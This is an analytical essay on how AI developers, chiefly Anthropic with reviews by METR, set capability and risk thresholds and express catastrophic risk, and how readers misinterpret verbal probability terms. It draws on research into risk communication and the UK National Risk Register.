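Thresholds are usually vague about severity too. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which could cover both 1,000 deaths and 100,000. Its threshold for novel weapons is more specific, as a footnote sets the scale at events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But even when thresholds specify severity, a company that has crossed two of them can't use them to determine which risk is larger or where the next safeguard would prevent more harm.

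Telling a decision maker only whether a model has crossed a threshold also leaves out how close the model is to it. Suppose a company considers safeguards necessary once a model scores 50% on some test. Three models in a row score 5%, 25% and 49%, and each time the board hears that the model is below the threshold. The next model scores 51%, and the board hears that safeguards are now necessary, although this is the smallest increase in the series. If the board had seen the scores, it would have had time to prepare between the first and third models.

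Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to deal with this by building a safety margin into its tests, with a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It instead asked for informal estimates of how further training would improve the test results. Those estimates would be useful to a board, but a bare statement that a model is below the threshold leaves them out.

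### Letting a risk threshold set the capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose supplying the missing information by deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company would first set a risk threshold. It would then build a risk model, which describes how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold. The company would also use the risk model to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit, and would apply them when a system reaches the capability threshold.

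The arithmetic is simple with invented inputs. Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model enables an attack that kills 100,000 people, and its analysts expect one serious attempt every two years. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the capability threshold is the test result that corresponds to that much help. If safeguards stop nine in ten attackers from using the model at all, the limit rises tenfold, to 2 points. If the expected number of attempts then rises tenfold, the limit returns to 0.2 points. The company would have a reason to change its capability threshold whenever the threat environment changed, and a way to calculate the change.

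Koessler and colleagues argue that a stated limit on risk would help align companies' conduct with what society cares about, and let them spend on safety consistently across different dangers. It would also make it harder for companies to estimate a risk first and then decide that the estimated level is acceptable. A company that has committed to a level of risk rather than to particular safeguards can switch to better safeguards as it learns of them.

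Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. In the example above, a tenfold error in the number of attempts produces a tenfold error in the capability threshold. A company with a numerical limit also has an incentive to produce estimates that fall below it. Choosing the limit requires weighing potential harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards, and deciding how to handle uncertainty in all of them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make that choice.

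They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds, but base most decisions on the capability thresholds. The risk threshold should inform a release decision but not determine it. US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds similarly, to work out which safety measures are adequate. Most other industries use them more directly. A company estimates the risk, compares it with the limit, and adds safety measures until the risk is below the limit.

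Companies have been slow to adopt even the modest version. In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and nearly all the companies lacked a quantitative risk tolerance, another name for a risk threshold. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 finding about missing quantitative thresholds suggests little had changed by then.

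### Thresholds from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to carry out much of this procedure with actual figures. They want a common minimum that outsiders can audit and that every company has to meet, while any company remains free to be stricter. For misuse of AI, their common unit is expected harm per year. They divide each danger into pathways, such as a particular kind of attacker using a particular method, and calculate for each one:

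expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences across pathways.

A hacking attack usually has several stages that must all work, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Moderate gains at each stage can therefore produce a much larger gain overall, which a reader of test scores could easily miss. In an invented example, an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, and the whole attack succeeds 3.1% of the time. If AI raises each stage to 70%, the attack succeeds 16.8% of the time, more than five times as often. With 1,000 attempts a year and $2 million of harm per success, AI raises expected annual harm from $62.5 million to about $336 million, an increase of about $274 million.

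The estimated harm also depends on how the company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers, less than 1 if access is restricted, and possibly more than 1 if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter it. If the factor were 0.2 for vetted customers and 3 for published weights, the same model would add $55 million of harm a year in the first case and $820 million in the second, a difference that a test of its hacking ability would not detect.

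The real figures start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines global spending on cybersecurity with two surveys, one of British businesses and one of American individuals, both scaled up to the world. The lower bound is the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, in 859,532 complaints. That is about 3% of the global estimate, so a threshold based on reported losses alone would badly understate the harm.

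The rest of the calculation is much less secure. Anterola and colleagues base their view of what models can do on a test in which AI agents attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, and they acknowledge that it does not directly estimate success in real crime. They chose illustrative values for attack volumes, success rates and release conditions, to be used until structured expert estimates and incident data can replace them. The evidence is weakest for the release factors, which matter most to an executive choosing between a restricted and an open release.

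The output would also be hard to check against experience. California's law on frontier AI uses a cutoff of $1 billion in damage, which is 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline. If an AI model added that much harm in a year, nobody could detect it in a global total that is uncertain by hundreds of billions of dollars, so the verdict would depend entirely on the risk model.

The main calculations assume that AI increases the number of attacks and their success rate, but not the harm per successful attack. This is reasonable for ransomware and fraud, but it also leaves out most of the tail risk, which comes from the possibility that AI makes the worst attacks worse, for instance by letting a small group bring down a power grid. The general formula allows the harm per attack to change, so a later version could include this possibility.

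Anterola and colleagues apply the same structure to biological weapons and conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. They present the exercise as a way to identify what is missing. This is awkward for decision makers because the method gives no figure for attacks that could kill millions. Such attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to count, whereas cybercrime is common enough for surveys and complaints to support an estimate.

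The paper doesn't estimate expected harm from AI that automates AI research, because such AI has no single route to harm and could worsen many other risks. It proposes measuring the pace of AI progress, establishing a baseline trend, and checking whether a new model departs from it. The paper says the resulting minimum already covers the language of all three companies.

### When the baseline moves

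Any measure of added harm needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline is especially important when a company argues from marginal risk. Companies have a sound reason to argue this way, because holding back a model can prevent only the harm that the model would have added. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses to improve its safety measures while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the responsible ones lose their ability to do safety research.

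But the baseline may include models that other companies released using the same argument, and then the "boiling frog" drift compounds. Suppose three companies each release three models a year, and each accepts a new model if it raises the total risk by no more than 20% above that of existing models. Every release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each one adds the full 20%, the total risk after nine releases, or one year, is 1.2^9, or about five times the starting level. After thirteen releases it is more than ten times as high, and the chance of Event D has risen from 0.001% a year to about 0.01%. The baseline is also hard to lower, since a company can't recall a model once it has published the weights.

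A fixed baseline prevents this drift. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. In its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares what a team could do using its model with what the same team could have done in a world that had, for example, only the best models of 2023. Measured against 2023, each release in the example would show the total increase since then. But a fixed baseline gets harder to use as it ages. Nobody can observe what attackers would be doing in 2026 without the models of the last three years, so the comparison depends more and more on guesswork.

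Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its small share, it has to discuss in its risk report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what the benefits are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A director who receives both the absolute and the marginal figures can spot the drift, provided the figures are comparable from year to year.

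### A close call on automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had a real test in 2026. The company worries about this ability because it could make all the other dangers develop very quickly. Under the current wording, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would cross the threshold, and so would a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The acceleration counts only if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the pace, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

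Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Researchers' productivity can rise more than the pace of progress, because an experiment that takes minutes to write may still have to wait for a training run. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, put their own speedup at about twelve times, while outside evaluators put the speedup in model progress at about two.

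The wording dates from 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this threshold in its opening chapter as one of two that the company changed that year. The company revised the other, for novel chemical and biological weapons, on 26 May to match more closely the threat it had in mind. It now applies to a model that could stand in for one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

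The July change dealt with a case in which AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without help from AI, but AI tools have brought it back up to the old pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but that rate is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this doesn't count, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and a steady pace might stay steady. The reasoning makes sense. The change also settled a doubtful case in favour of "not crossed", a week before 15 July, the date of the models that the August report assessed.

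In that report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" and told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold.

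The disagreement was over a very small difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the private report's own figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold. The private report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

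No one can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to settle whether a threshold like this has been crossed. For October 2026, most of METR's team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9. Changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. A board would therefore learn more from "about 2, and possibly anything from 1.3 to 3" than from "crossed" or "not crossed".

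People outside the company can't check the judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Capability thresholds are supposed to be testable, but here only Anthropic and one invited reviewer, METR, could see most of the relevant results. METR has at least been willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the previous report, from February, found that the company's case did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk.

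Five days after METR's November review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner found the announcement in an amendment to the company's prospectus for investors. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on a doubling that it expects. That rule makes sense, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. But Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

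The consequences are also still unclear. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold by keeping and analysing records of all its critical AI development, running ambitious security projects, and testing its models' alignment systematically. The policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model that has crossed the threshold. The November decision names no such model, and Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. An investor who read the filing learned that the company had met an important safety threshold, but very little about how likely a catastrophe had become. By contrast, METR had concluded in its review of the July models that the risk was low, whether or not they had crossed the threshold.

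### Should companies be able to move their thresholds?

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would still like them to honour thresholds when they think a crossing shouldn't count. If a company follows its threshold only when it agrees with the result, the threshold adds nothing to the company's judgment at the time.

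One reason to let companies revise thresholds is that they write them before they understand the capabilities involved. Anthropic calls its policy a living document and admits that its threshold for automated research has been difficult to define in practice. Its 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, didn't call for them. If it had been unable to change the threshold, it would have spent money and effort on safeguards it no longer thought necessary. Companies that could never revise a threshold would also have good reason to make it vague, or to set it so high that they would never reach it.

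Some revisions have strengthened Anthropic's policy. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and it has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, and the company publishes a list of them. But Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026, and few directors or legislators could keep track of what "not crossed" meant in each.

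Companies could stay free to revise their thresholds and still let readers see the effect of each revision. When a threshold has changed since the last report, the company could give its verdict under both the old and new wording. It could also do as Koessler and colleagues propose and keep a fixed risk threshold behind a capability threshold that can change. It would then have to show that a model just below the new capability threshold still poses no more than the accepted risk. Anthropic's policy sets no numerical risk threshold, so readers of the August report could see that two capability thresholds had changed, but not whether the company was now accepting more risk.

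## What does a reader understand by "very low but not negligible"?

In its risk reports, Anthropic compares its models with capability thresholds. It also rates, in words, how large each catastrophic risk is once its safeguards are in place.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated four threats.

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models that have access to an organisation's systems | Very low but not negligible |
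| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Chemical and biological weapons of known types | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Directly below these ratings, Anthropic wrote that it believed the risks were "low" for all four threats. So "low" was both the highest rating in the table and the summary of all four ratings. If a director remembers only the summary, a later move from "very low" to "low" will look like no change.

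The phrase about sabotage dates from 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic assessed a new model, Mythos Preview, and judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating stayed the same even though the company thought the risk had risen. Even a director who read the whole sentence couldn't tell whether the risk had grown by a tenth or tenfold.

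In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By then it had renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings". (A misaligned model is, roughly, one that acts on aims its developers would object to.) Mowshowitz recounts that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

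The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also revised its February risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding the eleven-month gap in its filters. Mowshowitz says the rating went from "very low" to "low". The February rating was therefore one step too favourable, but nobody outside the company can work out how much difference in risk one step represents.

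### Do the words have a numerical meaning?

Neither the February report nor the August report seems to define its risk ratings. Anthropic introduced the February ratings without any percentages or ranges. Mowshowitz, who went through the August report section by section, didn't think there was a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and called the conclusion "kind of vibey".

Anthropic and its reviewers have mostly explained the phrase with other qualitative terms. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains "very low but not negligible" to mean that the models did not pose a "significant" risk of contributing "significantly" to a later catastrophe. A reader who was unsure what "very low" meant still has to decide how large a risk, and how large a contribution, would be significant.

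The closest the opening part of the February report comes to a number is a footnote in which Anthropic says it is most concerned about sabotage that would make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. This figure describes how much the sabotage would raise the risk, not how likely the sabotage is, and it depends on a starting probability that Anthropic doesn't state. If the chance of event D in the four-event example were 0.001% a year, a 50% increase would raise it to 0.0015%. If the chance were 1%, the same increase would raise it to 1.5%.

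The outcome is also only loosely defined. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves legal definitions to other documents. The table gives no period for its ratings. Anthropic's method covers both the marginal risk of its own systems and the absolute risk if all developers had similar models and practices, but the table has only one rating per threat, so a reader can't tell which risk is "very low".

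This matters because Anthropic concluded from the "low" ratings that its work to date passed a societal cost-benefit test. If the chance of event D were 1% a year instead of 0.001%, the expected loss would be a million deaths a year instead of 1,000. Many people would call either chance "low", but few would think the same benefits could justify both.

### Likelihood and confidence in one word

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which states likelihood and confidence separately. In August, it combined the two into a single rating for misalignment risk. The arguments supported "very low", but because uncertainty had grown, the company rated the risk "low".

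Doubt about the reasoning behind a very small risk estimate should usually raise the estimate, because the true risk can be hundreds of times higher but can't be much lower in absolute terms. However, a reader who sees only "low" doesn't know whether the company has good evidence of a low risk or weak evidence of a very low one.

The right decision depends on how good the evidence behind the rating is. If the evidence is good, more of it will probably not change the board's mind, and it is more useful to ask whether another safeguard is worth its cost. If the evidence is weak, it may be better to pay for an outside investigation, or to wait for one before the next release. A later change in the rating is just as ambiguous. A return to "very low" next year could mean either that the models have become safer or that the company has become more confident in the same estimate.

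Two organisations that have long used verbal ratings rate likelihood and confidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, has a different set of terms for each. *Intelligence Community Directive 203*, which sets rules for US intelligence analysts, also forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Anthropic could have written in August that the risk was "very low" and that its confidence in this had fallen, which is about what it believed.

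### How people read probability words

*Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, describes a 1951 intelligence report that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A senior State Department official asked Kent what the phrase meant, and Kent said he personally put the chance of an attack at about 65%. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the board members who had agreed on the wording what chance they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

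Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few terms. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take about 5. Similar scales are now common, but people don't necessarily read the words as the scales define them.

The best evidence comes from the IPCC's terms, in which "very unlikely" means a probability below 10% and "very likely" means above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave 223 people sentences from the reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. Some participants saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range next to each term. People read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. Participants who saw the ranges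 gave answers closer to the official meanings and distinguished the terms better.

The same researchers and Michael Smithson then ran a much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages. The pattern was the same nearly everywhere. So a typical reader of "very unlikely" probably imagines a larger risk than the writer intended, and the error isn't limited to American students or to readers of English.

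Numerical ranges help most when they appear right beside the term they define. In *Verbal probabilities*, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the US intelligence terms on 924 people. Without guidance, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. This rose to 66% when the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", though about a third of answers still fell outside the range. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when the reader pointed at the term, made no substantial difference. A definition in an appendix to a risk report would therefore probably help little.

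In both systems, the terms mostly describe probabilities of several per cent or more. Tail risks are much smaller, so the usual scales barely cover them.

| Scale | Terms at the low end | Event C (0.1%) | Event D (0.001%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | "Almost certainly not": about 2–12% | No term | No term |
| US intelligence | "Almost no chance": 1–5%; "very unlikely": 5–20% | No term | No term |
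| IPCC | "Exceptionally unlikely": below 1%; "very unlikely": below 10% | Exceptionally unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Side effects of medicines, EU | "Very rare": below 0.01%; "rare": 0.01–0.1%; "uncommon": 0.1–1% | Uncommon | Very rare |

Only the scale for medicines separates C from D, and patients misread it badly. *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (Peter Knapp, D. K. Raynor and Dianne Berry, 2004) reports on a survey of 120 patients taking statins. Some read that inflammation of the pancreas was a "rare" side effect, and their average estimate of its chance was 18%. Others read that it affected 0.04% of patients, and their average estimate was 2.1%. The first estimate was 450 times too high and the second about 50 times too high. A few very high answers may have pulled up both averages, but the number was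 clearly less misleading than the word.

If directors respond to Anthropic's ratings as these patients did, they will on average take "very low" to mean a risk of several per cent or more. Anthropic's analysts may well mean something far smaller. Some directors may also treat "very low" as zero, as some bidders did in McClelland and colleagues' insurance experiments, and the average would not show this.

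"But not negligible" may be an attempt to reach that second group. Probability phrases suggest how large a chance is, but they also direct attention either to the event happening or to it not happening. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed this in *The directionality of verbal probability expressions* (1999) by asking people whether a patient should try a treatment. About nine in ten were in favour when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third were when it was "quite uncertain" that it would, although people gave the two phrases similar numerical values. "Very low" directs attention to the catastrophe not happening, while "not negligible" directs it to the chance that it will. A director who wants to approve a release can accurately quote the first half of Anthropic's phrase, and a colleague who wants to delay can just as accurately quote the second.

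### Words about disasters

People also read the same word differently depending on the event it describes. In *Using specific language to describe risk and probability*, Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag (2003) gave students a forecast with a 10% chance of either a hurricane or a snow flurry in Boston. Students chose stronger probability words for the hurricane. Readers expected writers to do this, so they discounted the words when the event was serious. Patt and Schrag worried that the IPCC's fixed meaning for each word would lead people to underestimate the chance of severe events, because readers would correct for exaggeration that the IPCC's words didn't contain.

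Hurricanes are also much rarer than snow flurries in Boston, though, and people read a probability word as a smaller number when the event is rare. In *Communicating environmental risks*, Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) tried to separate the effect of severity from the effect of rarity. They varied how bad an outcome was without making it seem more or less common, and people gave the same word a higher number when the outcome was worse.

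AI catastrophes are both severe and unprecedented, and these two features influence readers in opposite directions. No experiment described here settles which influence is stronger. A writer who uses "unlikely" for both a temporary outage and a catastrophe shouldn't assume that readers will infer the same probability for each. In Anthropic's table, for instance, a reader may interpret "very low" differently for biological weapons than for automated research, which could bring great benefits as well as harm.

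### Multiplying words

Readers of the August report have to interpret many such words, because Anthropic built its argument about misalignment out of them. It defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards fail to prevent. It then divided misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (it shows up in a wide range of situations), and unknown misalignment that depends on a particular context. For each kind, the risk is a product:

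risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

Breaking the risk into factors improves on a bare "low". A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can look for the factor they dispute, and an analyst can see where better evidence would help most. But calculating the risk this way requires numbers, and Anthropic argued for its inputs in words. It called unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". For known misalignment, it called the expected harm "low" and catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated".

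Describing probabilities in words can lose a lot of information. Suppose a report calls a harmful event "unlikely" and says that the harm is "likely to be mitigated". A reader might take "unlikely" to mean anything from 5% to 35%, and "likely" to mean anything from 55% to 85%. Official definitions of "unlikely" are about as wide, at 20–45% for US intelligence analysts and 0–33% for the IPCC.

| Reading | Event occurs | Harm is mitigated | Chance of unmitigated harm |
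|---|---|---|---|
| Most reassuring | 5% | 85% | 5% × 15% = 0.75% |
| Middle of both ranges | 20% | 70% | 20% × 30% = 6% |
| Most alarming | 35% | 55% | 35% × 45% = 15.75% |

The most alarming reading implies a risk 21 times as high as the most reassuring one. "Unlikely" contributes a factor of seven to this spread. "Likely to be mitigated" contributes a factor of three, because the chance that the harm isn't mitigated runs from 15% to 45%. If the harm would be 100,000 deaths, the expected loss is 750 deaths on one reading and 15,750 on the other. Most readers will fall between these extremes, but every further factor described in words widens the spread. If readers also disagreed tenfold about how many people the event would kill, the highest estimate would be 210 times the lowest.

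Even the lowest reading, 0.75%, is more than seven times the yearly probability of event C and 750 times that of event D. Multiplying the probabilities that readers attach to two ordinary words gives a result far above a tail probability. If Anthropic's analysts think the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000, their readers can't work out that figure from "unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated".

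Risks described in words are also hard to add together. Anthropic argued that the risk from the three kinds of unintended misalignment was "very low", and separately called the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low". As Mowshowitz points out, the second claim already puts the overall risk at "low" or higher, since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If both claims had been numbers, anyone adding them up would have noticed this.

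Anthropic also combined four arguments to conclude that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Two of them support "unlikely" and two support "somewhat unlikely". Whether together they justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and would move to 20% after hearing either of the stronger arguments alone, or to 30% after hearing either of the weaker ones. If the four are independent, hearing all of them should bring the reader down to about 1%. If they all rest on one assumption, they are closer to a single argument, and the figure should stay near 20%. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if its first one, about the limits of what the models can do, were false. So the four arguments are at least partly dependent, and this reader should end up somewhere between 1% and 20%.

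METR reviewed this part of the August report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions before they published. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

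In May, METR (2026) had also agreed with February's rating of "very low" for automated research, despite finding Anthropic's case for it inadequate. That can be reasonable, since METR has its own knowledge of what the models can do. But a board will tend to take the agreement as confirmation, and agreement on an undefined term confirms very little. METR could mean 0.01% and Anthropic 2%, and both would use the same phrase, just as Kent's board members agreed on "a serious possibility" while meaning different odds.

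Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Mowshowitz accepted several of Anthropic's claims and still leaned towards calling the overall risk "medium". He may think a catastrophe is more likely than Anthropic does, or he may agree about the probability but have a stricter standard for "low". A reader can't tell which, and Mowshowitz and Anthropic might not be able to either without exchanging numbers.

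### The case for words, and for words with ranges

People usually defend verbal ratings by saying that numbers imply more precision than the evidence supports. The August argument relies heavily on judgment and on experience with earlier models. If Anthropic had written "0.03%", readers might have assumed that the figure had been calculated, and newspapers would have quoted it without its caveats. A vague word at least looks like a judgment. Kent met the same objection from colleagues he called "poets", who thought that a numerical scale implied an exactness that intelligence work could never have.

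A verbal estimate can also allow for disagreement among the people who write a report. On automated research, Anthropic wrote in August that the probabilities were hard to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. A single number would have misrepresented the staff who disagreed with it.

Both points are objections to a single exact figure, not to a range. A range such as "between 0.001% and 1% a year" honestly shows how poor the evidence is. If staff disagree, the company can publish their lowest and highest estimates, and a board would learn more from those than from a word all the staff could accept. Anthropic already ranks "very low" below "low" and has moved a risk from one to the other, so it must have some idea of where the boundary lies. Writing that boundary down wouldn't require better evidence than it used to make the move.

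A stronger objection is that defined words may not be worth keeping. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (David Mandel and Daniel Irwin, 2021) tested words, numbers and the two together on 1,202 participants. Numbers, with or without words, communicated the intended probabilities better than words alone, but adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit. On this evidence, the range communicates the probability and the word is a convenience. Board members will use a short label in discussion whether or not the report supplies one, but they may then repeat it without its range.

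Defining these words also creates boundaries, and a company may be tempted to keep its estimate just below one, as with capability thresholds. If "very low" covered everything from 0.001% to 0.1% a year, a risk could also grow almost a hundredfold without a new label. So Anthropic's April phrase, "higher than for previous models", would still be useful, preferably with an estimate of how much higher.

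Using these invented ranges, with "low" meaning 0.1% to 1%, Anthropic could have reported its August judgment on misalignment like this: "Our arguments suggest a very low risk (0.001–0.1% a year) of a catastrophe that kills more than a million people. We have become less confident in those arguments since February, so we rate the risk as low (0.1–1% a year)." Readers could still misunderstand the numbers, and Anthropic's estimates could still be wrong. But METR could say whether its own "low" fell in the same range, Mowshowitz could say whether his "medium" meant more than 1%, and a director could ask what it would take to bring the estimate back down to the first range.

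## What does a risk matrix show, and what does it hide?

If the makers of a risk matrix define its likelihood and impact categories in numbers, readers can look up what "low likelihood" means, which they can't do with a phrase like "very low but not negligible". A matrix also fits dozens of risks on one page. But it hides all differences between risks in the same cell, and for the rarest and worst events those differences can be enormous.

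### How the UK government builds its matrix

The National Risk Register is the public version of the UK government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The current edition, published in July 2026, covers 95 risks and scenarios, from heatwaves to terrorist attacks. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) explains how officials place them on a five-by-five grid.

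For each risk in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of the event excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance that this scenario happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious threats such as cyber attacks, which change faster. They also score the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and combine the scores into one impact level. The register gives examples of what the levels mean.

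| Level | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The scales for likelihood and deaths are logarithmic, with each step up multiplying the value by about five. This lets the register distinguish between fairly small probabilities. It splits probabilities up to 5% into three bands, whereas the standard vocabulary of UK intelligence analysts has one term for all of them, "remote chance".

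In the 2026 matrix, a pandemic has likelihood 4 and impact 5, which means the government sees a 5–25% chance, within five years, of a catastrophe in which up to half the population falls ill. A failure of the water supply is in the same cell, so the matrix doesn't show which of the two is worse, or by how much.

The register separates likelihood from confidence better than most verbal ratings do. In the 2023 edition, officials rated their confidence in each score and drew lines from the dot on each risk's page to show the uncertainty. They left these lines off the main matrix, so a reader who looks only at the matrix sees every score as equally certain.

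The 2023 matrix also grouped some sensitive risks and plotted each group at its average score. On a logarithmic scale, this understates the worst risks in a group. If one attack scores 1 for impact and another scores 5, their average is 3, which corresponds to 41–200 deaths. But if the two are equally likely, the average death toll is more than 500.

### Where AI appears in the register

AI does not appear on the matrix as a separate risk. The UK government classes it, like climate change, as a chronic risk, which is a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The government assesses chronic risks separately. Its *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) explains that traditional probabilistic assessments are less effective for chronic risks because these risks are systemic and enduring.

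AI can still influence the scores of other risks, because officials must consider how chronic risks such as AI worsen each sudden emergency. *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (Cabinet Office, 2026) mentions the rapid spread of AI in announcing new entries for cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems.

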